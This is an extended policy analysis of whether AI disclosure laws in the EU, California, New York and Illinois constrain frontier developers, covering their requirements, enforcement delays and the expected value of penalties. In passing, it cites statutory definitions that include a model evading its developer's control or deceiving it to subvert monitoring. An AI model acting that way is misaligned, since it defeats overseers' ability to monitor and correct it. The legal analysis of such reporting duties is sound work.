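# Can disclosure-only rules constrain AI developers when penalties are months or years away?

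## What the AI disclosure laws require, and what it would mean for them to constrain anyone

The European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws that require developers of advanced AI models to disclose information about them. Depending on the law, a developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and manages severe risks from its models, describe each new model on release, summarise its training data, or report serious incidents to a public authority. Most of these laws carry fines, but a fine can come months or years after the duty takes effect.

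A company that faces no penalty this year might still obey an AI disclosure law, because it expects a penalty later or because customers, employees and journalists read what it publishes. It might also publish a document that satisfies the wording of the law and otherwise carry on as before. To tell these cases apart, we have to be clear about what the laws require, which is often more than disclosure, and what would count as an effect.

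### Five laws and their penalties

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can perform many different tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Article 53 applies to everyone who provides such a model. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

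Three U.S. state laws cover frontier models: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three set a computing threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and put their heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", a company above that threshold with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. California also has AB 2013, a training data law with no size threshold, which applies to any generative AI system released since 2022 that Californians can use.

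| Law | What the developer publishes | What goes to a public body | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | A summary of training content | Technical documentation, on request | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Nothing further | Notice that the model exists; serious incidents | As for Article 53 |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; periodic summaries of risk from internal use | $1 million per violation |
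| New York RAISE Act | As SB 53 | As SB 53, but incidents within 72 hours; a registration statement | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing registration |
| Illinois SB 315 | As SB 53, plus a redacted audit report | As the RAISE Act | As the RAISE Act |
| California AB 2013 | Documentation of training data | Nothing | None in the statute itself |

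The state laws are similar because two of them are based on the first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics that a framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations the developer applies, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using a model inside the company. The bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few specified dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

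New York and Illinois adopted the ten topics almost word for word. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, where the Californian text has only "describes", a difference that may matter one day. It also gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to consider further reporting requirements. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an annual audit by an independent third party, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as having no analog in the other two states.

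Much of this disclosure never reaches the public. In Europe, providers keep the technical documentation until the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, or a national authority requests it. In California, incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use are exempt from the state's public records law, and outsiders will see only an annual digest that names no company. California also requires reports of only a small set of incidents. Theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

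A frontier developer below the revenue threshold that disclosed nothing would break SB 53 without risking the law's main fine. SB 53 requires all frontier developers, whatever their revenue, to publish a short report with each new model and to report critical incidents, and it bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The short report gives a website, a contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. But the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, as do the corresponding clauses in New York and Illinois.

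European fines can be much larger. The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the AI Act, supplies misleading information when asked for documents, or refuses access to a model for evaluation. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while California can collect at most $1 million for a single violation. California's SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation, so a long-running breach could add up to more, but the gap remains wide. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties.

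California's AB 2013 requires developers to post documentation about their training data on their websites, according to the legislative counsel's digest printed with SB 53. AB 2013 sets no fine of its own, so a public enforcer would probably have to rely on the state's general law against unfair competition.

### Disclosure, adherence and substance

These laws differ in how much they bind developers, though people often call them all "transparency laws". A *disclosure-only rule* requires a developer to publish or report something but sets no standard for the conduct described. An *adherence duty* requires a developer to follow its own published document, whatever that document says. A *substantive duty* requires a developer to meet a standard of conduct that the law itself sets, such as reducing a risk.

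AB 2013 is the purest disclosure-only rule of the five. A developer can comply whether it licensed every text it trained on or copied the open web, provided it describes what it did. Europe's public summary of training content works the same way, as do the American reports on new models, the incident reports and the registration statements. The incident-reporting clause, for example, requires nothing further of a developer that reports on time, however severe the incident.

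Few of the laws require only disclosure. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the penalty clause lists failure to comply with that framework as a separate breach. New York and Illinois copied this duty to comply. In Europe, Article 55 goes further by obliging providers to test their models adversarially and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the text. A provider that fully disclosed a risk and did nothing about it would breach Article 55, but it would breach California's law only if its framework had promised action.

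Two provisions fit the scheme less neatly. SB 53 bars a large frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This sets a standard for what the developer says about its conduct, but not for the conduct itself. The Illinois audit requirement obliges the developer to let an auditor check whether it has met its existing standards, most of which it wrote itself, but adds no new safety standard.

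The value of an adherence duty therefore depends on what the company bound by it chooses to write in its own framework. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in *SB 53* (2025), their September 2025 analysis of the bill, that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" and simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The word "whether" seems to leave developers considerable discretion. On outside testing, for example, a framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, which Latham & Watkins read as a self-described policy commitment and not an obligation to use them.

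Requiring a company to follow its own published framework bears hardest on the company that promised most. If a company writes that it will not release a model above a stated capability threshold until outside testers have confirmed that a named safeguard works, an attorney general could prove a breach. A company that writes only that it weighs a range of relevant factors before release can hardly breach its framework at all. Any competent lawyer will therefore suggest promising less. Some things discourage this: a framework that omits one of the ten topics does not comply, the "in detail" wording in New York's requirement may give the attorney general there an argument against vagueness, and rivals' frameworks are online for comparison.

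A developer may also lawfully change its framework, even to lower its own standard. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Europe's substantive duty to "mitigate" risk also leaves open how much mitigation is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers may choose to sign to help show compliance, fills part of the gap. Signatories with systemic-risk models commit to writing a safety framework and sharing it with the AI Office. The framework includes their own criteria for judging whether a risk is acceptable, so the duty again depends partly on the provider's own text. The Code still has some legal weight. Under Article 55, providers who follow neither an approved code nor a harmonised European standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", and Article 101 requires the European Commission to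 take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

### How California came to rely on disclosure

California's legislature had first tried something closer to a substantive duty in SB 1047, which it passed in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both that bill and SB 53. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a large model, to put cybersecurity safeguards in place, be able to shut the whole system down, and take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. The bill also forbade the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, required a third-party auditor, and set up a state Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance. Penalties could reach 10% of the computing cost of training for a first offence and 30% for repeat offences. Because the bill covered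 models that cost over $100 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first offence would have started at around $10 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. He accepted the need for enforcement, writing that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". But he wanted a solution better grounded in evidence, and he convened a group of academics and policy experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to develop one.

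The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency about risks and mitigations, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. It argued for disclosure partly by pointing to tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. On this view, AI developers know more about their models' dangers than anyone outside, so the law should first make them share what they know. The argument is a good one, but it supports only disclosure that gives outsiders new information, and a duty to post a document can't guarantee that.

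SB 53 was the attempt to put the report into law, and in the summer of 2025 it looked stronger than the final statute. The committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), proposed amendments that required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give an industry of AI auditors time to grow. The same amendments set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The amendments would also have set stricter requirements for developers' documents. A developer would have had to describe its testing procedures "in specific detail", publish its assessments of risk from internal use, disclose the constraints it had put on outside testers, and explain any decision to go ahead with a release that would pose a catastrophic risk.

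By September, amendments to meet opponents' concerns had removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The assessments of internal use became confidential summaries for the state's Office of Emergency Services. The July version had required developers to report any unauthorised access to model weights, but they now had to report it only if someone was hurt. The bill no longer protected contractors, who include many outside testers, as whistleblowers. The attorney general could no longer update by regulation which developers the law covers, though the Department of Technology could now recommend changes to the legislature. Committee staff noted that the audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent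 evaluation, and called the final enforcement provisions much more lenient than those of SB 1047.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still objected that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They asked that companies get at least 60 days to correct a breach before facing a penalty. Newsom signed the bill without that provision on September 29, 2025.

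New York then made a similar change within a few months. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, written while the RAISE Act awaited the governor's decision, noted that the New York bill prohibited deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a standard SB 53 lacked. The bill set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reported that, after negotiations with the governor, language close to California's replaced much of the text. The amended Act does not contain the prohibition, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records that the maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million.

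Both states, then, dropped the substantive duty first and replaced it with an adherence duty. Illinois partly reversed this in July 2026 by requiring the audit that California had dropped. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the other two states, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a shift from transparency to verification. That seems right about the audit, but the developer still writes the framework that the auditor checks.

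### What would count as constraint

Saying that SB 53 "works" can mean several things. The least demanding is only that developers post their framework on their website, publish the model report when they release the model, and send incident reports to the state on time. Anyone can check the public documents online. A missing or late document is easy to notice, and the developer has little room to argue about it.

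A more demanding reading is that the document must be both true and useful to its readers. Every sentence in a framework may be accurate without the whole revealing when the company would hold a model back, an outcome this report calls *formal compliance*. The law bans misleading statements, but proving a falsehood usually takes inside knowledge, and SB 53 protects employees who report violations to the attorney general only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. SB 53 also permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though the developer must describe and justify them and keep the full text for five years. The only obvious legal argument against an accurate but uninformative document is that it does not really "describe" what the statute lists.

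The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that the reports developers publish with their models vary widely in depth, which can create a false impression that some models are safer than others. A developer that tests thoroughly and reports what it finds may look worse than one that does little testing.

Disclosure rules constrain a developer in the sense that matters most for safety if they change what it does as well as what it publishes. For example, the company might run a test it would have skipped, delay a release, or spend more on guarding its model weights. In SB 53's opening findings, the California Legislature declared a more modest intent, "to create more transparency", and added that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care. The statute requires that care only so far as a developer has written it into its own framework.

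On any of these readings, a rule constrains a developer, in the sense used here, if the developer acts differently than it would have without the rule. Comparing a developer's behavior before and after a law takes effect can therefore mislead in either direction. A company may start publishing more in the month a law takes effect because a large customer insisted on it. Another may change nothing and still be constrained, because it would have published less without the law.

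The second possibility is the hard case, and it is the usual one among the leading developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the committee in a letter supporting SB 53 that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having adopted similar approaches. The legislature likewise found that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, and that the problem was developers whose reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. If Anthropic published a framework in 2024 and another in 2026, the second is not evidence that the law had any effect.

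The best reply is in the same letter, where Anthropic argued that without a law, competition could push developers to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" as their models grew stronger. On this account, SB 53 sets a minimum standard and should have no visible effect until a developer tries to do less than it requires. Anthropic already publishes its practices and has an interest in its competitors having to do the same, so the letter is not neutral evidence. But the mechanism is plausible, and if it is right, the law should lead developers to keep safety and disclosure programs they would otherwise have cut back.

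When a law stops a developer from weakening its safety commitments, it leaves few traces, so the evidence has to come from cases where developers would act visibly differently if the law did not constrain them. Developers that published nothing before the law applied are more informative than those that did. Changes to a published framework are also informative. A company that weakens a commitment shows that the law did not keep it to that commitment, and a company that drafts a weaker version and then drops it may leave a record with employees or in court. Comparison with similar developers outside a law's reach can help, though almost every leading developer sells in both California and the EU. Companies' own statements are some evidence, but less reliable because a company rarely gains by admitting that it acted well only because of the law.

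The laws also overlap, so when a developer writes one framework to satisfy the EU, California and New York, nobody can isolate its response to any one of them. Latham & Watkins advise developers that already have programmes for California and New York that Illinois will require only modest adjustments before the audits begin. While the other laws are in force, each of the later state laws may change very little beyond the 72-hour deadline, the registration and the audit. If California repealed SB 53, the New York statute would matter much more, even though its text would be the same.

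Even if a company was already publishing its safety framework, a disclosure law lets an attorney general sue over what the framework says. Before SB 53 applied, a developer that broke a promise in its framework risked only some embarrassment. Now it has to amend the framework publicly or risk a penalty for ignoring it. How much this influences the people deciding whether to release a model depends on how likely they think a lawsuit is and how soon they expect it.

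## The enforcement gap: from a law's adoption to a paid penalty

Five intervals separate the adoption of a disclosure law from the payment of a penalty. The law's duties begin to apply some time after adoption, and the regulator may have to wait longer before it can penalise anyone. Somebody then has to discover a breach, a regulator or court has to decide on a penalty, and the company has to pay, often after appealing. Statutes normally fix the timetable up to the day the regulator can begin imposing penalties. The time needed to detect a breach, decide the case and collect the money depends on the regulator, the courts and how hard the company contests the case.

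The *enforcement gap* runs from the day a duty takes effect to the day someone can penalise a breach or, on a stricter measure, the day someone does. It excludes the months between a law's adoption and its application. The two end points can be years apart. California's attorney general has been able to sue under SB 53 since its duties began, so the gap there is zero by the first measure. But a company deciding how much effort to put into its framework will also consider when a lawsuit is likely.

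### The dates the statutes fix

| Law | Adopted | Duties apply | Penalties possible | Later dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | June 13, 2024 (in force August 1, 2024) | August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 for models on the market before August 2, 2025 |
| California SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | – |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025, amended 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | – |
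| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | Audits from 2028 |

Europe's one-year gap comes from Article 113 of the AI Act, which sets when each part of the law applies. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* reproduces the current text. Chapter V, which contains the duties for general-purpose models, applied from August 2, 2025. Chapter XII, which contains the penalties, applied from the same date "with the exception of Article 101", which lets the Commission fine the providers of these models.

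The Commission's powers to investigate are in Chapter IX, which is not among the chapters that applied early. They therefore took effect only on the Act's general start date, August 2, 2026, according to DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge. For a year, the AI Office could not fine a provider or compel one to hand over documents or give access to a model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) says the office could only engage informally. No national regulator could step in, because the AI Office has sole authority to enforce these rules (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

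Under the American laws, the entire delay comes before the duties take effect. New York gave developers about a year to prepare and Illinois gave them about half a year, during which developers have no obligations under either law. By contrast, a European provider that launched a new model in the autumn of 2025 had to meet all the requirements of Chapter V immediately but faced no fine if it didn't.

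If a breach of SB 53 goes unpunished for a long time, it may have been hard to discover or prove, or the attorney general may have prioritized other cases. The statute's timetable does not cause the delay.

### A model released in February 2026

Suppose a company put a newly trained general-purpose model on the EU market on February 5, 2026. The duties in Article 53 applied from that day, as did those in Article 55 if the model posed a systemic risk. The Commission could not fine the company until August 2, 178 days later.

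Even then, the Commission could not have imposed a fine immediately. Before fining a provider, it must send preliminary findings and give the provider time to answer in writing. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for these cases, requires at least 21 days for that answer. The regulation entered into force only on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Even an impossibly fast case under these rules would not have produced a fine until about the end of August, nearly seven months after the model's release.

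Leading developers can replace a model much faster than that. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on that same February 5, 73 days after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a company would launch two more models before August 2.

The Commission could still fine the company after it had retired the model, because the fine falls on the provider. Delay weakens its other remedies more. An order to restrict or withdraw a model achieves little once customers have moved to a newer one, and a training-data summary published half a year late is of little use to someone deciding whether to build on that model.

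Each successor brings its own duties, and a company that omits the same document every time may be worsening its legal position. The implementing regulation gives the Commission five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine, but if the conduct is "continuing or repeated", the five years start only when it stops.

The example applies only to a model that is new in the Commission's sense. Article 111 of the Act gives providers until August 2, 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance. In its non-binding guidelines, the Commission treats a model as the same model from its first large pre-training run onward, however much its original developer modifies it later. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* concludes that the 2027 deadline covers a model already on the market before August 2, 2025 throughout its lifecycle.

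So if the February release was a further-trained version of a model on sale in July 2025, its maker may have no duties under Chapter V until August 2027, even if the release has a new name and version number. Outsiders often won't be able to tell, because companies don't always disclose which pre-training run a release comes from. The Commission will already have its enforcement powers when the duties for these older models begin, so there will be no wait between the duties and the power to penalize breaches, but the duties begin three years after the Act entered into force.

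### Detection, decision and collection

How long a breach stays hidden depends largely on the kind of breach. Anyone can notice that a training summary is missing from a company's website, but a skipped risk assessment is much harder to notice from outside. Until August 2026, the AI Office had no power to demand the paperwork.

Others can bring a breach to the Commission's attention. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists three such routes:

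- A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain about the model's provider.
- A national market surveillance authority can ask the Commission to use its powers.
- The Act's scientific panel can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports that the scientific panel of 60 experts had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August 2026. By then, the AI Office had launched a tool for whistleblowers who work with model providers and a separate channel for companies that build on the models.

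Once the AI Office suspects a breach, it can request documents, evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to take corrective measures. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before evaluating the model or requesting measures. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A case can therefore change a company's conduct without leading to a fine.

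The rules set minimum times for the company to respond but no deadline for the Commission to decide. In the European Commission's official FAQ, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office calls informal compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" even after August 2026.

Christoph considers the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the closest precedent. Its duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, but none of the early proceedings produced a fine in the first year. This suggests that a regulator with powers and experience can open a case quickly and still take more than a year to impose a penalty. The AI Office has less experience than the Digital Services Act team had.

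The Commission has five years to fine a company for a breach, and every request for information, request for access, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years. If a company broke a duty in February 2026 and corrected the breach that month, the Commission would have until February 2031 to fine it, or until February 2036 if it kept restarting the period. The period stops running while the Commission's decision is before the Court of Justice. Once a fine becomes final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and that period stops running if the Commission gives the company time to pay or a court suspends payment.

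The Commission can act against a company well before this process ends. The implementing regulation lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. To do so, it needs a prima facie finding of an infringement and must show urgency because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. A missing training summary seems unlikely to meet that test.

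### Can the Commission punish a breach from before August 2026?

Two hypothetical companies each launched a new model in October 2025 without publishing the summary of training content. One published it in May 2026, while the other still had not on August 3.

The company that is still in breach has the weaker defence. Its duty to publish the summary continues until it does so, and from August 2 the Commission can fine it for failing to publish. A fine for the days since then would not be retroactive. The Commission might also count the ten months before August when it sets the amount, and the company would have a stronger objection to that.

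It is unclear whether the Commission can fine the company that caught up in May. The text of the Act favours the Commission. Article 113 postponed Article 101 but not the duties, so the company did break the law in October 2025, and Article 101 does not limit fines to infringements after a certain date. The implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted less than two weeks before its powers began, counts the five years from the day of the conduct and makes no exception for conduct before August 2026. It would have been a natural place to rule out fines for the first year if the Commission had wanted to. But the regulation is procedural, so it can't give the Commission a power that the Act withholds.

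The company would probably reply that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one applicable when the offence was committed, and that no fine was applicable in October 2025. This protection refers to criminal offences, so the company would first have to persuade a court that it extends to a regulatory fine of this size. The Commission could answer that Article 101, including the maximum fine and start date, had been public since July 2024, so nobody could claim surprise. The objection seems serious to me only for breaches that had fully ended by August 2, 2026, but it could well succeed for those.

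In the timeline published with its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission says it will enforce the duties from August 2, 2026, "including with fines", but does not say whether those fines can cover earlier conduct. Covington (2025) quotes a Commission Q&A about companies that signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice but do not carry out every commitment immediately. Until August 2, 2026, the AI Office "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act" and will treat them as acting in good faith.

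In the weaker wording of the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office "will not necessarily" consider such signatories to have broken their commitments. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *What a grace period for AI companies means* that the Commission at first denied that a grace period existed, while internal documents and private meetings confirmed it as an incentive to sign. A signatory fined for its first year could argue that it had relied on the promise, but Meta could not make that argument because it did not sign.

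Law firms' descriptions of the year seem to conflict, mostly because the firms were answering different questions. DAC Beachcroft wrote that the EU had provided no "grace period" or "pause", while Bristows' *EU AI Act* found what amounted to an informal grace period for signatories. King & Spalding told readers that signatories "effectively have until August 2026" to bring new models into full compliance. The duties bound everyone from August 2, 2025, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2025) states that the late start of enforcement did not change that. Whether the AI Office would pursue anyone during the year was a policy choice, but the law determines whether it can later act on breaches from that year.

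Even if the Commission can't fine a company for a breach that ended before August 2026, it can now ask the company about that breach. A company that lies about that period in reply to a formal request commits a new breach, so a fine for the lie would not be retroactive.

### How the wait can grow after adoption

Legislators can also move the dates. In the summer of 2025, according to King & Spalding, the Commission ruled out postponing any of the AI Act's deadlines. That November it proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed some of them.

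The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, as Reed Smith notes, six days before duties for "high-risk" AI systems were due to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned, to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. They will apply from August 2, 2028, to systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

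The Omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models, and the Commission's powers over their providers began on schedule, as Wilson Sonsini confirmed in August 2026. For high-risk systems, it postponed the date the rules apply, which is different from widening the enforcement gap because a company can't breach a duty that doesn't yet apply. But a provider that has until August 2027 to bring an older general-purpose model into compliance has now seen the EU postpone a deadline in the last week before it arrived.

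The US Congress could delay enforcement of a state law without changing the law's text. In May 2025, congressional leaders considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing any law on AI or automated decision-making, but Congress removed it from the budget bill that July. Under such a ban, California could still have passed SB 53, but its attorney general could not have enforced it until about 2035.

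Other attempts followed. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) describes two. One was a proposed provision in the annual defence bill to preempt, or override, state laws on the risks of AI. A bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general opposed it in November 2025. In the other, the Federal Communications Commission inquired into whether it could preempt state AI laws under telecommunications law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 23 colleagues replied that the agency had no authority to do so. In December 2025 President Trump also signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

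As of early December 2026, SB 53 remains in force, and New York has opened registration for developers ahead of January 1. A legal challenge could still delay enforcement even if it fails, because a court could suspend a state law for months while considering the case. A federal law that replaced the state duties with its own would probably bring a new regulator and a new application date.

### What delay does not explain

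Some conduct would go unpunished even if every penalty were available from the first day, because the laws' coverage is limited. SB 53's main fine does not apply to smaller frontier developers. In Europe, providers of open-source models without systemic risk must have a copyright policy and a training summary, but not the full technical documentation.

Lack of staff causes delay only in the intervals that depend on the regulator. The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose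 models alone. The Omnibus has given the AI Office more work, including supervising many AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model.

More staff would help the AI Office find breaches and finish cases sooner, but they would not have allowed it to fine a provider in the spring of 2026, because Article 113 delayed its power to fine. The year without powers may even have eased the staff shortage a little, since the AI Office used it to set up the teams and procedures it would need. If the first fine for a breach from August 2025 arrives in 2028, the statutory delay will account for one year of the wait, and finding, investigating and arguing about the breach will account for the rest.

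## Does a distant penalty deter?

A fine that arrives in 2028 for a breach in August 2025 may come too late to affect anyone's decisions in 2025. A sceptic about disclosure rules can turn that worry into an argument with three premises:

1. A developer compares what it would gain from a breach with the penalty it expects, and breaks the rule if the gain is larger.
2. Delay shrinks the expected penalty until it is smaller than the gain.
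3. Nothing other than the penalty makes the breach costly.

If all three premises are true, the rule does not constrain the developer until the penalty is close. The third premise leaves out customers, employees and investors, who can react to a published document without waiting for a regulator. The first two concern only the fine, and whether they hold depends a good deal on the kind of breach the developer is considering.

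### What a late fine is worth today

The first premise comes from economics. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break a law when they expect to do better by breaking it than by using their time and money some other way. Becker meant the analysis to cover every kind of violation, from murder to tax evasion and traffic offences. If a breach brings in Y, and the offender has a probability p of paying a fine f, the expected value of the breach is

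EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U is the value the offender places on an amount of money. For a company that cares only about the average outcome in dollars, this simplifies to Y − p × f. The breach pays if the gain is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it.

Becker's formula has no term for time, so a law with an enforcement gap needs two more factors. One is the chance that the rule is still enforceable when the case ends, since legislators may postpone or override it in the meantime. The other is the ordinary discount for paying later. A company that earns 15% a year on its money needs only about $76 today to cover a $100 fine in two years. This gives:

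expected penalty = probability of a penalty × size × chance the rule survives × discount for delay

Suppose a breach is worth $200 million to a developer and the likely fine is $300 million. The rule has an 80% chance of surviving, the fine would come two years later, and the company discounts at 15% a year. These numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the factors interact.

| Probability of a penalty | Expected penalty if immediate | Expected penalty after two years | Fine needed to outweigh the gain after two years |
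|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $270 million | $163 million | $367 million |
| 30% | $90 million | $54 million | $1.1 billion |

At 90%, the delay determines whether the penalty exceeds the company's gain. An immediate penalty would cost the company $70 million more than it gained, while the delayed one leaves it $37 million ahead on average. Discounting and the risk of repeal together bring the expected penalty below the $200 million gain. Discounting alone would leave it at $204 million, and the risk of repeal alone would leave it at $216 million.

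At 30%, removing the delay would raise the expected penalty from $54 million to $90 million, but the breach would still be profitable. If the breach were worth only $20 million, it would be unprofitable at any of these figures, with or without the delay.

Under these assumptions, delay cuts the expected penalty by about 40%. That changes a company's choice only when an immediate penalty would have exceeded the gain by less than about 65%, so the second premise is true only within that range.

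A 90% chance of a fine is also generous. In *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime and punishment, Nagin points out that the probability of punishment depends on the probability of each step leading to it. Here, somebody has to discover the breach, the regulator has to bring a case, and the case has to end in a fine. For the overall chance to be 90%, each step needs a chance of about 97%. If each step has a two-in-three chance, the overall chance is about 30%.

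The chance of discovery might be close to 97% for a missing training summary, but not for a skipped risk assessment. Even for the missing summary, the chance of a penalty could fall below 97%, because the AI Office prefers to begin with informal dialogue and a company that then publishes may never pay anything. For breaches that are hard to see from outside, the low chance of a penalty is a bigger problem than the delay.

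The 15% discount rate could be too low for this industry. A company that thinks the next two years will determine its market position may value money now far more than money later. At a 50% annual rate, the $270 million penalty shrinks to $96 million.

### Eight minutes of revenue

Under California's SB 53, the size of the fine matters more than its timing. The law caps the fine at $1 million per violation, and many violations would cost less because the amount depends on severity (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Even if the court ruled on the day of the breach, the attorney general would need about 222 violations at the maximum fine to outweigh a $200 million gain,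 assuming a 90% chance of winning each claim.

Some lawyers, however, expect the $1 million maximum fine to encourage companies to comply and keep records. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025), for example, calls it "a high ceiling." This view is more plausible than a comparison with revenue suggests, because a company deciding whether to break a rule weighs the fine against what that breach would save or earn, which can be small.

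Suppose a developer already has a safety framework and would save $200,000 in staff and legal time by not updating and posting it. The omission is easy to spot, so the 90% probability applies again. Even discounted for the two-year delay, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of about $544,000. This is more than the developer would save, so it should post the updated framework.

Suppose the framework promises that outside testers will finish before a release, and they need another week. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $1.3 billion a week. If releasing early raised one week's revenue by 1%, it would bring in about $13 million before costs, or 13 times SB 53's maximum fine. That penalty is large enough to get a framework published, but by itself it will seldom stop a release that the framework forbids. New York's $3 million penalty for later violations changes little, since it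 equals less than half an hour of the same revenue.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act ties the maximum fine to a company's turnover in the preceding financial year, and turnover can grow while a case is pending. In competition cases, the Commission takes "preceding" to mean the last full year before its decision. If it reads the AI Act the same way, a company that broke the Act in 2025 and was fined in 2028 would face a maximum based on its 2027 turnover.

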